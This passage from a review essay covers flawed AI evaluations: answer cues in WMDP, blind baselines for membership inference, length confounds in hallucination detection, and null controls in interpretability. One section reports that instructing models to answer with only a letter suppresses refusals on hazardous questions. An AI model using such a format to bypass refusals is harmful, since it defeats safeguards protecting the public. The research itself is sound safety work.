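Filtering lowers the score with or without the 405 questions. Including them mainly changes how much knowledge seems to remain. A score of about 40% suggests that a filtered model still knows a fair amount, while 34% is much closer to guessing.

The results on the 405 questions are hard to explain by test-taking tricks alone. A model that had read little about the subject should still be able to pick the longest option, yet filtering lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on these questions and only about 9 on the others. The unfiltered model was probably using some knowledge of biology to answer them. But the filtered models still got about half of them right, so cues or more general knowledge must help too.

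The 868 questions may also contain cues that the three models missed. Chandak and colleagues report such a case in GoldenSwag, a corrected version of the common-sense test HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a model trained on the options scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

O'Brien and colleagues also took 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options and computed the length-adjusted probability a model gave each answer on its own. This is close to how Lin and colleagues first scored TruthfulQA's options. The filtered models did about as well as guessing. Tricks such as picking the odd one out don't work in this format because a model can't compare the options. The format is also harder, so it could miss knowledge that a model would show if given the options.

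A claim that knowledge has been removed usually rests on a score falling towards 25%. Cues can keep the score up after the knowledge is gone, which makes the removal look incomplete. A method could also lower the score by making the model worse at multiple-choice questions, without removing any knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a similar possibility by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them wasn't due to the filtered model's unfamiliarity with the format.

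In another of their experiments, scores probably rose for the wrong reason. They trained models on biology texts that another model had deliberately filled with errors, expecting this to lower scores further. Further training the filtered models on these texts often raised their scores instead. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better from the options. They did not test this explanation, but the models are unlikely to have learned correct facts from false statements.

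The same doubt applies when an attacker seems to recover unlearned knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP after such an attack. The longest option was correct for 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, and for one of the other seven. Some of the apparent recovery could therefore come from better guessing, but 28 questions are too few to establish this.

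### Forcing a letter suppresses refusal

WMDP scores are weak evidence of whether a model would refuse to help. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. With the options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused without the options. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

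The researchers then varied the prompt to find the cause. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. As a proxy for refusal, they used the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I can't". This was about 50% when the prompt contained only the question and the options, and fell to about 5% when they added the instruction to give only a letter. So the instruction, rather than the presence of options, suppressed refusal.

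In part, this means that Llama followed the instruction, since a reply that begins with a letter from A to D can't begin with "I". Epifantsev and colleagues looked for a deeper conflict between answering and refusing by disabling the ten attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, that most promoted the answer letters. This raised the probability of a reply beginning with "I" from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads in the same layers made little difference. Refusal did not return in Qwen, so the evidence for this mechanism comes from one small model.

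Suppressing refusals is useful for WMDP's original purpose, because refusals can hide whether a model still has dangerous knowledge. But it would be a mistake to treat the score as a measure of how safely the model behaves.

### What success without the question means

As in NLI, a model that succeeds without part of the input may still use that part when it is available. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this on six commonsense datasets. They searched for pairs of questions where the right answer to each was also a wrong option for the other, then gave both questions the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain". A model that ignored the question could therefore only score at chance, as with Niven and Kao's negated claims.

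Balepur and Rudinger found 820 such questions and tested 12 models on them. The models ranked almost the same as on the original datasets, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt, where 1 means identical order. They concluded that no model ranked high mainly because of cues in the answer options. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but rankings would also stay the same if all the models relied on cues to a similar degree. A claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge depends on its score, and a ranking doesn't show how many points of that score come from cues.

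Succeeding without the question can also take real knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three tests and asked them to reason before answering. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. The researchers read 180 of the reasoning traces on ARC. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, such as one number looking "messier" than the rest, but more often it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it then chose the right answer, compared with 9% where it chose a wrong one.

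Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the traces passed three standard checks, and the researchers confirmed one explanation by editing the item. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini picked the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer to the hidden question, Gemini chose the bottle. The researchers could not rule out that models had seen some of the questions in training, although none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word.

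*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into an automatic check. Three strong models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. The tool flags a shortcut if they choose correctly but another model judges that the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models chose correctly on 83% of items, but the tool flagged only 6%. On a validation set, its best judge agreed with human annotators about the match on 82% of items, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut". Across 12 benchmarks, removing the flagged items didn't change the ranking of ten models.

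The 6% probably underestimates the share of TruthfulQA items that contain a usable shortcut. The question about the lake is easy to guess from its options, so BenchMarker would probably pass that item, even though picking the odd one out also solves it. The check covered three strong models, and a weaker model might use the trick. A model that remembers an item from training could also reproduce both the question and the answer, and BenchMarker would count this as legitimate inference. Its separate search for test items online found 47% of TruthfulQA's.

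Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options and having the model write its own answer, which a second model compares with a reference answer for meaning. They tested this on mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify. Even a small checking model agreed with the program almost perfectly (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Multiple-choice results agreed poorly (0.26), mostly because models picked correct options for problems they could not solve unaided. On WMDP, though, written answers would bring back the refusals that the letter format suppresses, so a low score could mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that it won't give it.

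## Predicting the label without the model: membership inference and hallucination detection

Unlike a partial-input baseline, which omits part of each test item, a blind baseline predicts the label without using the model that the test is about. Blind baselines are a strict check on membership inference, the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. The answer is a fact about the model, so a rule that doesn't use the model should do no better than guessing.

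*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces membership inference to genomics, where researchers showed that an attacker could use a database's published statistics to infer whether a particular genome was in it. Most attacks on language models rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. The simplest attack measures the probability of the whole text. Others correct for how predictable the text is in general, for example by using how much a file-compression program can shrink it or the probability another model assigns it. Min-K% Prob averages the probabilities of only the least probable words, on the theory that text outside the training data is more likely to contain a few very improbable ones.

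Researchers call these methods attacks because an outsider could use them to learn, for example, that a certain patient's record was in a hospital's training data. Auditors use them to look for copyrighted books in training data, to check whether a model was trained on benchmark questions, and to test unlearning. In an unlearning audit, they compare texts the model was trained to forget with similar texts it never saw. If an attack can tell the two groups apart, they conclude that the unlearning left traces. But an attack may separate the groups even after perfect unlearning if they also differ in some other respect, and every unlearning method will pass if the attack is too weak to detect membership.

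### How members and non-members came to differ

The usual way to evaluate an attack is to train a model on a random half of a dataset and see whether the attack can tell that half from the other. This is expensive with a large language model, and for existing models, researchers often have no random sample that the developer held out of training. According to *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), two groups instead took likely members from public sources that developers widely use for training, and non-members from the same sources but from after the model's training cutoff. Both reported that their attacks worked well, with AUROCs of up to 0.8. At least ten new attacks followed in 2024, and most of the papers tested them on these datasets or similar ones.

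In WikiMIA, one of the most widely used of these datasets, members come from pre-2017 Wikipedia event pages and non-members come from pages from 2023 or later. A reader who can tell a page about 2015 from one about 2023 could separate members from non-members without access to a model.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* how well simple rules can predict membership without the model. Their date rule extracts every date in a text and predicts "member" if all of them fall before a cutoff, because texts seldom mention specific future dates. Their bag-of-words classifier learns from 80% of the texts which words are associated with membership, then labels the other 20%. Their third method searches for rare words or short phrases that occur in many more members than non-members, and predicts "member" for any new text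 that contains one. It suits tests that require a low false alarm rate, since it only has to be right about the few texts it selects.

On WikiMIA, a rule using only dates identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, and the bag-of-words classifier identified 94.7%. The best published attack, an extension of Min-K% Prob that uses the model, identified 43.2%. A blind rule scored higher than the best published attack on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined.

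| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Metric | Best attack | Blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Pages from after the start of 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% (bag of words) |
| BookMIA | Excerpts from books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 (bag of words) |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia text from before March 2020 | Pages created after August 2023 | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 (rare words) |
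| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 (bag of words) |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% (dates) |
| arXiv, one month against one month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% (rare words) |
| LAION-MI | Images with English captions | Images with captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% (rare character strings) |
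| Gutenberg | Old books added to Project Gutenberg before February 2019 | Old books added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% (rare character strings) |

Some of these wins depend on how the comparison is set up. The BookMIA classifier could learn character names from one excerpt and recognise them in another from the same book. When Das and colleagues split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test portions, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.803, below the attack's 0.880. But a blind rule should score 0.5 on a sound dataset, so 0.803 still shows that this dataset is unsound.

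### Attempts to remove the bias

Three of the datasets were designed so that members and non-members would be alike. One of them, LAION-MI, is used to test attacks on image generators trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. Its non-members come from a related collection with captions in other languages. Its makers filtered the images by the same quality score LAION used, translated the captions into English with a language model, and kept a subset in which a classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart on average. Das and colleagues looked for single characters that still differed. Non-breaking spaces appear in 0.30% of the members' captions and in none of the non-members', because the translation model cannot produce them. Stray Russian letters are also more common among members. These clues are too rare to matter on average, but a test at a 1% false positive rate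 depends on small groups of unusual items.

The Gutenberg dataset contains only books from 1850 to 1910, so the members and non-members are about equally old. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the front of each book, for example by replacing ".htm" with ".html" at the end of a link. The rare-string search used such differences to identify 55.1% of members. It identified 16.6% from the text of the books alone, slightly less than the best attack but far more than the 1% expected from guessing.

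The one-month arXiv split came closer to working. It used only papers from the month before the training data ended and the month after. Even so, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that March, or a file name connected with a conference deadline. Signs of membership were much weaker. A list of words such as "speaker-dependent" caught 2.7% of members, and the best attack caught 2.5%. The narrow window seems to have removed most of the bias along with most of the attack's apparent success. It also limits any conclusion to papers from a single month.

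Other groups found the same problem in 2024, and some of them included people who had built the datasets. One was Meeus, who had led the work on the arXiv and Gutenberg sets. Meeus and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on six datasets, and its AUROC was often higher than those of the published attacks. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLM Dataset Inference* that Min-K% Prob separates texts by period rather than by whether a model trained on them.

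*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by using the Pile, a public training dataset with its own test set. The team ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which are open models trained on the Pile. No attack reached an AUROC of 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code. On the Pile as a whole, the attacks scored between 0.511 and 0.558 against the largest model. To explain the better results in earlier papers, the team built the two "Temporal" datasets in the table, and the attacks did better as the time gap grew.

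Duan and colleagues also questioned whether membership is the right thing to measure. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's Wikipedia test articles also occur in its training data, so parts of these "non-members" were in the training set. When the researchers changed a few words in a member, the attacks labelled the result a non-member, often more confidently than they did real non-members. This is a problem for measuring privacy risk, because a leaked medical record with two words changed can still expose the patient.

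### What attacks can do on random splits

Das and colleagues describe the attacks as doing "worse than chance" on these datasets, where "chance" means the score of a blind rule. The phrase makes the result sound stronger than it is. An attack that truly detects membership with an AUROC of 0.6 would still score far below the bag-of-words classifier on WikiMIA. The classifier also has the advantage of training on labelled members and non-members, which attacks such as Min-K% Prob don't need. The comparison shows that researchers can't use these datasets to tell whether an attack works. For that, they need members and non-members that differ only by chance.

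Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran such a test with a much stronger attack. They drew a pool of texts from C4, a large dataset of web pages, and trained each model on a random half of the pool. To attack one model, they trained 128 others, called reference models, in the same way but on different random halves, so about half of the reference models had trained on any given text. For each text, they compared the losses (a measure of how improbable a model makes a text) of the reference models that had and hadn't trained on it, to estimate what loss to expect in each case. They then checked which case the target model's loss fitted better. This accounts for some texts being easy to predict whether or not a model has seen them.

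The attacks targeted models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to its size. The AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Since the split was random, a rule that ignored the model would score about 0.5, so the information behind the higher scores must have come from the model. Success did not rise or fall steadily with size. An 85-million-parameter model had the highest AUROC, and the billion-parameter model scored 0.553.

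Repeating the training data made the attack easier. With a 44-million-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.620 after one pass through the data, but 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues halved the data and trained on it twice. More reference models would probably not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUROC by only 0.2%.

An outsider could seldom carry out this attack on a commercial model, because it requires training many similar models on similar data. Its results are better read as an estimate of how much a well-equipped attacker could learn. The models tested were also small by current standards. A modest average doesn't mean that every text is safe. Texts that a model saw late in training tended to be easier to identify, and the attack's success on a text did not correlate with whether the researchers could get the model to reproduce it.

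*CheckMIABench* (2026) tests attacks that need less compute, on clean data. It uses a version of Pythia saved partway through training, with texts used in training before that point as members and texts used after it as non-members. Blind rules can't separate the two groups. None of the attacks has an AUROC significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On the smallest model, one attack caught 2.5 times as many members as guessing would at a 1% false positive rate, but its advantage shrank on larger models.

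*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) summarises the 2024 debunkings as finding that every attack they evaluated did no better than random once members and non-members came from the same distribution. This slightly overstates even the results of Duan and colleagues, and it would be wrong as a claim about membership inference in general. Hayes and colleagues show that language models leak some information about membership, though extracting it takes far more effort than the earlier papers suggested.

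### Blind baselines in later audits

Newer datasets have the same flaws as older ones. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) extended the blind tests to images by training simple classifiers on features such as texture. On one set of photos from Flickr, the blind classifier reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.740 for the best published attack. On a set whose non-members are AI-generated images, it reached 0.999 against 0.840. A blind classifier also reached 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, an update of WikiMIA that is no better than the original.

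The blind classifiers did better than the published attacks on four of the eight datasets with a published attack score, and worse on the other four. On WikiMIA-hard, for example, the best attack scored 0.640 and the blind classifier 0.577. The gap is consistent with some real detection, but a better blind classifier might close it. On LAION-MI's images, the blind catch rate was 1.1% at a 1% false positive rate, which is close to chance, so the dataset's problem seems to lie in the captions.

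*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies the same check to unlearning audits. The paper draws its unlearned and never-seen passages at random from one collection of Wikipedia text. Its attack uses only the last few words of each passage, so the paper also compares the wording of those endings across the two groups. For images, it trains a classifier to test whether one can tell the groups apart without the unlearned model.

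When auditors can't obtain a random split, a blind baseline lets them estimate how much differences in the data contribute to the result. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from many tables how to predict a missing column in a new one. They used dataset inference, which tests whether a whole table was in the training data and which Maini and colleagues had applied to language models. They ran it on the model under audit, then on a "blind" model trained on none of the tables. Any success on the blind model must come from differences between the tables themselves.

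For the model SAP-RPT-1-OSS, the method scored 0.994 on the real target and 0.689 on the blind model, which is good evidence of leakage. The results for another model, TabDPT, were much less clear. Depending on which classifier made the final decision, the method scored 0.675 to 0.722 on the target and 0.611 to 0.686 on the blind model, and with one classifier it scored slightly higher on the blind model. Without the blind baseline, all three TabDPT results would have looked like moderate leakage.

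Wahdany and colleagues report the difference between the target's score and the blind model's score as the real signal, but this can exaggerate the signal. In a harder test, where the auditor knows only some non-members, the target, SAP-RPT-1-OSS, scored 0.652 and the blind model scored 0.442. The reported difference is 0.210, but the target beat guessing (0.5) by only 0.152. The remaining 0.058 comes from the blind model doing worse than guessing, which is not evidence that the target leaks anything.

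Other papers try to correct for the differences between members and non-members or to measure their effect. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) includes simulations in which non-members come from a shifted distribution, and attacks appear stronger than they are unless the analysis adjusts for the shift. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) proposes one such adjustment. The method learns from the available non-members how an attack's score varies with the type of data, then estimates the scores that non-members resembling the training data would have received. These estimates are only as accurate as the learned relationship. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members on quality, date and wording. It also has a deliberately shifted version that matches only the number and length of the texts, so researchers can see how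 an attack's score changes when quality, date and wording are not matched.

### Answer length and hallucination detection

Simple baselines have exposed similar problems in tests of hallucination detectors. A model hallucinates when it fluently states something that is false or that its sources don't support. Some detectors use the probabilities the model gave to its words. Others sample several answers and measure how much those answers disagree, or examine the model's activations, sometimes with probes like those researchers train to detect lying.

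To evaluate a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L, which measures an answer's word overlap with a reference answer, and counted any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that this rule penalises long answers. In its tests with Mistral 7B, answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below 0.3, even when they were correct. Because the labels partly depend on length, a detector that mostly measures length can look good.

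Some well-known detectors track answer length closely. Eigenscore, which measures how much a model's activations vary across several answers to the same question, had a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 for Mistral. When the researchers replaced the ROUGE labels with GPT-4o mini's verdicts, Eigenscore's average AUROC on Mistral fell from 0.817 to 0.656. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer overall, had the largest fall, from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of questions. *The Illusion of Progress* calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that figure is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

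GPT-4o mini also makes mistakes. On 200 answers that people had checked, its agreement with the human labels was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary answers. Still, GPT-4o mini's labels are a better guide than ROUGE's to how well the detectors work.

With those labels, length was still a strong baseline. The comparison below gives AUROCs averaged over three question sets, with five worked examples in each prompt.

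| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning between answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy outscored all three length rules on both models, but it beat the best one by only about 2 points each time. On Mistral, average length beat every other detector in the study. On Llama, variation in length beat Eigenscore but not perplexity. Two of the length rules aren't truly blind, since they require several answers from the model. Their success may partly reflect the same uncertainty that semantic entropy measures.

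Wrong answers also tended to be longer under the judge's labels, so the link between length and error is not just an artifact of ROUGE. A length rule could be useful where this pattern holds, but it would wrongly flag a correct answer with a long explanation. A detector that generates ten extra answers per question should have to do clearly better than a length rule.

### When someone else wrote the hallucination

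In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) traced a different artifact to the test items. They compared 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B, using six question-and-answer datasets. In four of these, including HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA, the answers were written in advance, and the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The model under test therefore processes an error that someone else wrote instead of hallucinating one itself, and its activations carry information about the wording of that error. A probe can learn what invented answers usually look like, or compare the two answers in the prompt, without detecting any uncertainty in the model.

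As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured only the similarity in wording between the hallucinated and correct answers. This control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It needs the correct answer, which these prompts supply but a detector wouldn't have in normal use. Methods that could exploit the artifact scored between 0.85 and 1.00 on some of these datasets.

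They tested the explanation more directly with DRIFT, their own probe of how activations change from layer to layer. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's pre-written answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. Errors in the model's own answers may also be subtler, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that artifacts explain much of the field's reported progress, but their results support this for only some methods. Five published detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on HaluEval even with the artifact present, so this artifact is unlikely to explain any high scores reported for them elsewhere.

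The other two collections, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain answers that models wrote freely and that people or another model labelled afterwards. On RAGTruth, where answers should be faithful to supplied documents, Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57. But their full results list 0.78 for a method based on how much activations vary between answers, 0.39 for PRISM, and no score for one method that needs pre-written pairs of answers. Most scores are close to 0.5, but the 0.78 needs an explanation before anyone can call the task unsolved.

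The low scores may also have a simpler cause. RAGTruth's labels come from a 2024 paper that predates Llama-3.3-70B, so they presumably describe answers written by other models. Llama's activations might reveal little about another model's mistakes even if they reveal a lot about its own.

Probes trained on labelled examples did much better on HaluBench. DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023 that reads a single layer, scored 0.911. Both averaged about 0.88 across 12 models. The wording control scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the full results, although the paper gives about 0.50 elsewhere. The probes beat even the higher figure by 14 points. Some of that lead could come from cues in the text that the control misses. A version of DRIFT trained on HaluEval's pre-written answers scored 0.725 on HaluBench, higher than the 0.640 it scored on HaluEval, so the two collections may share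 such cues.

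## Controls in which there is nothing to find

A null control, unlike a blind baseline, keeps the whole procedure but removes the thing it is supposed to find, so any positive result is an error. In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis picked out spots in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. According to *Go Figure* (2025), the study's point was that a scan involves a great many separate tests, and some will come out positive by chance unless the analysis corrects for their number. People often cite the study as proof of a broader claim, that brain scans are unreliable.

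*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need the same sort of control. The usual control is a network with random weights, which has the structure of the trained network but has learned nothing. A random network still passes on information about its input, so the control is not completely empty, and much of the argument over these controls is about how to treat that information.

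### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two null controls on several methods for producing these maps. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. A map that reflects what the network learned should change in both cases.

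Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. The plain gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score changes when each pixel changes, and GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network, passed both tests.

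Two other methods gave mixed results because they multiply the gradient by the image itself. A viewer could still make out a bird in their maps after the researchers had randomised much of the network. But the maps also show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer. Those signs stopped matching the original maps almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, a change that someone judging by eye could easily have missed.

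*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when tested on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. It highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from a random network's. A likely reason for the different outcome is that in a picture of a single bird, a good classifier should use the bird's outline, which an edge detector would also draw. The two results are compatible, since Guided Backpropagation can depend on the model and its maps of ordinary photographs may still give little sign that the model is broken.

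### Random labels for probes

Probes raise a different problem because they are trained. A probe that correctly labels words as nouns or verbs may have read the part of speech from the language model's activations, or it may have memorised each word's label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "run" might be an adjective wherever it appears. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

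Suppose a test has 100 words and two possible labels, and 90 of the words also occurred in the training text. Two probes each score 92% on the real labels. On the random labels, the first probe has memorised all 90 familiar words and guesses half of the other ten correctly, so it scores 95%. Its selectivity is 92 − 95 = −3 points, so it could have reached 92% on the real labels by memorising each word's usual part of speech. The second probe scores 60% on the random labels, which gives it a selectivity of 32 points and makes memorisation a much less likely explanation for its score on the real labels.

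Hewitt and Liang found differences of this kind on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have scored higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

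A probe that relies on a shortcut can still be highly selective, because randomising the labels breaks their link with every shortcut as well as with the property. Namjoo and colleagues' truth probes, for example, relied partly on negation, and could be highly selective because negation helps predict the real labels but not random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

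Low selectivity may also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective in the study, but another of the paper's tests suggested otherwise. The paper concludes that the probe may not be solely responsible for learning random labels. The control task only requires identifying the word, and activations usually contain enough information to do that.

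A better control keeps the suspected shortcut and removes only the property the probe is supposed to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't account for their success.

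### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Unlike a probe, which looks for a property the researcher chose in advance, a sparse autoencoder looks for features without the researcher choosing them. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation, a list of thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few of those directions. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept, such as legal terminology. Some researchers hope to use latents to spot signs of misaligned behaviour. There are too many latents to check by hand, so a language model usually describes each one from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The accuracy of these predictions serves as an interpretability score.

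In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. On the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The procedure did not score everything highly, since the score fell almost to chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

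This is probably because a random network still responds differently to different words. A latent that is active only for one word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model, as it should if those layers contain more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models. The autoencoders on the trained model had therefore captured something extra that the interpretability score did not reflect. The interpretability score also separated trained from random models better at small sizes, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which it separated them for a one-layer model.

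*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random network into a formal test. Researchers apply a method to the real network and to, say, 100 randomised copies. They count the copies that score at least as well as the real network, add one, and divide by 101. The result is a p-value, the probability of scoring this well if training had contributed nothing. With 100 copies, it can't go below about 0.01.

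The paper applied this test to probes on BERT. Probes on every layer beat guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no grammatical information. Much of that information is already in each word's representation before the first layer, and it survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training added rather than all the information a probe can read.

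In a third experiment, a linear probe on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variation using only the initial word representations, and about 38% after layers with random weights had processed them. With the trained layers, the probe did slightly better than with the initial representations and, by the end of the network, clearly better than with the random layers. The trained layers had learned something about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

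Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In their most successful version, each direction could move during training, but only within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. This version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It also matched full training on a test of editing one fact about a city without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

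The researchers describe these scores as evidence that the metrics can't certify meaningful features, but a direction can still learn a lot by moving 37 degrees from its starting point. It can then have a component of 0.6 times its length in a direction that training chose. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation the autoencoder could reproduce fell to 0.58, from 0.85 with full training, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Completely random directions did comparably well only on a test that picks the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as a text's language. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will fit by chance, as happened with the salmon.

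Korznikov and colleagues also ran the opposite kind of control, in which they knew what there was to find. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. This is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction scores than the partly random autoencoders provide, though real activations may have a different structure. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as an argument against using them.

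An explanation that passes a null control may still not be the right one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different parts of the network that could each perform the whole task. Each part could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. The network had learned its task, so there was a real mechanism to find, but the standard criteria did not single it out.

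Some researchers reply that an explanation needn't be unique, or even literally true, if it helps people predict and control a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this aim but points out that a test of usefulness also needs a null control. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

### Scores for doing nothing

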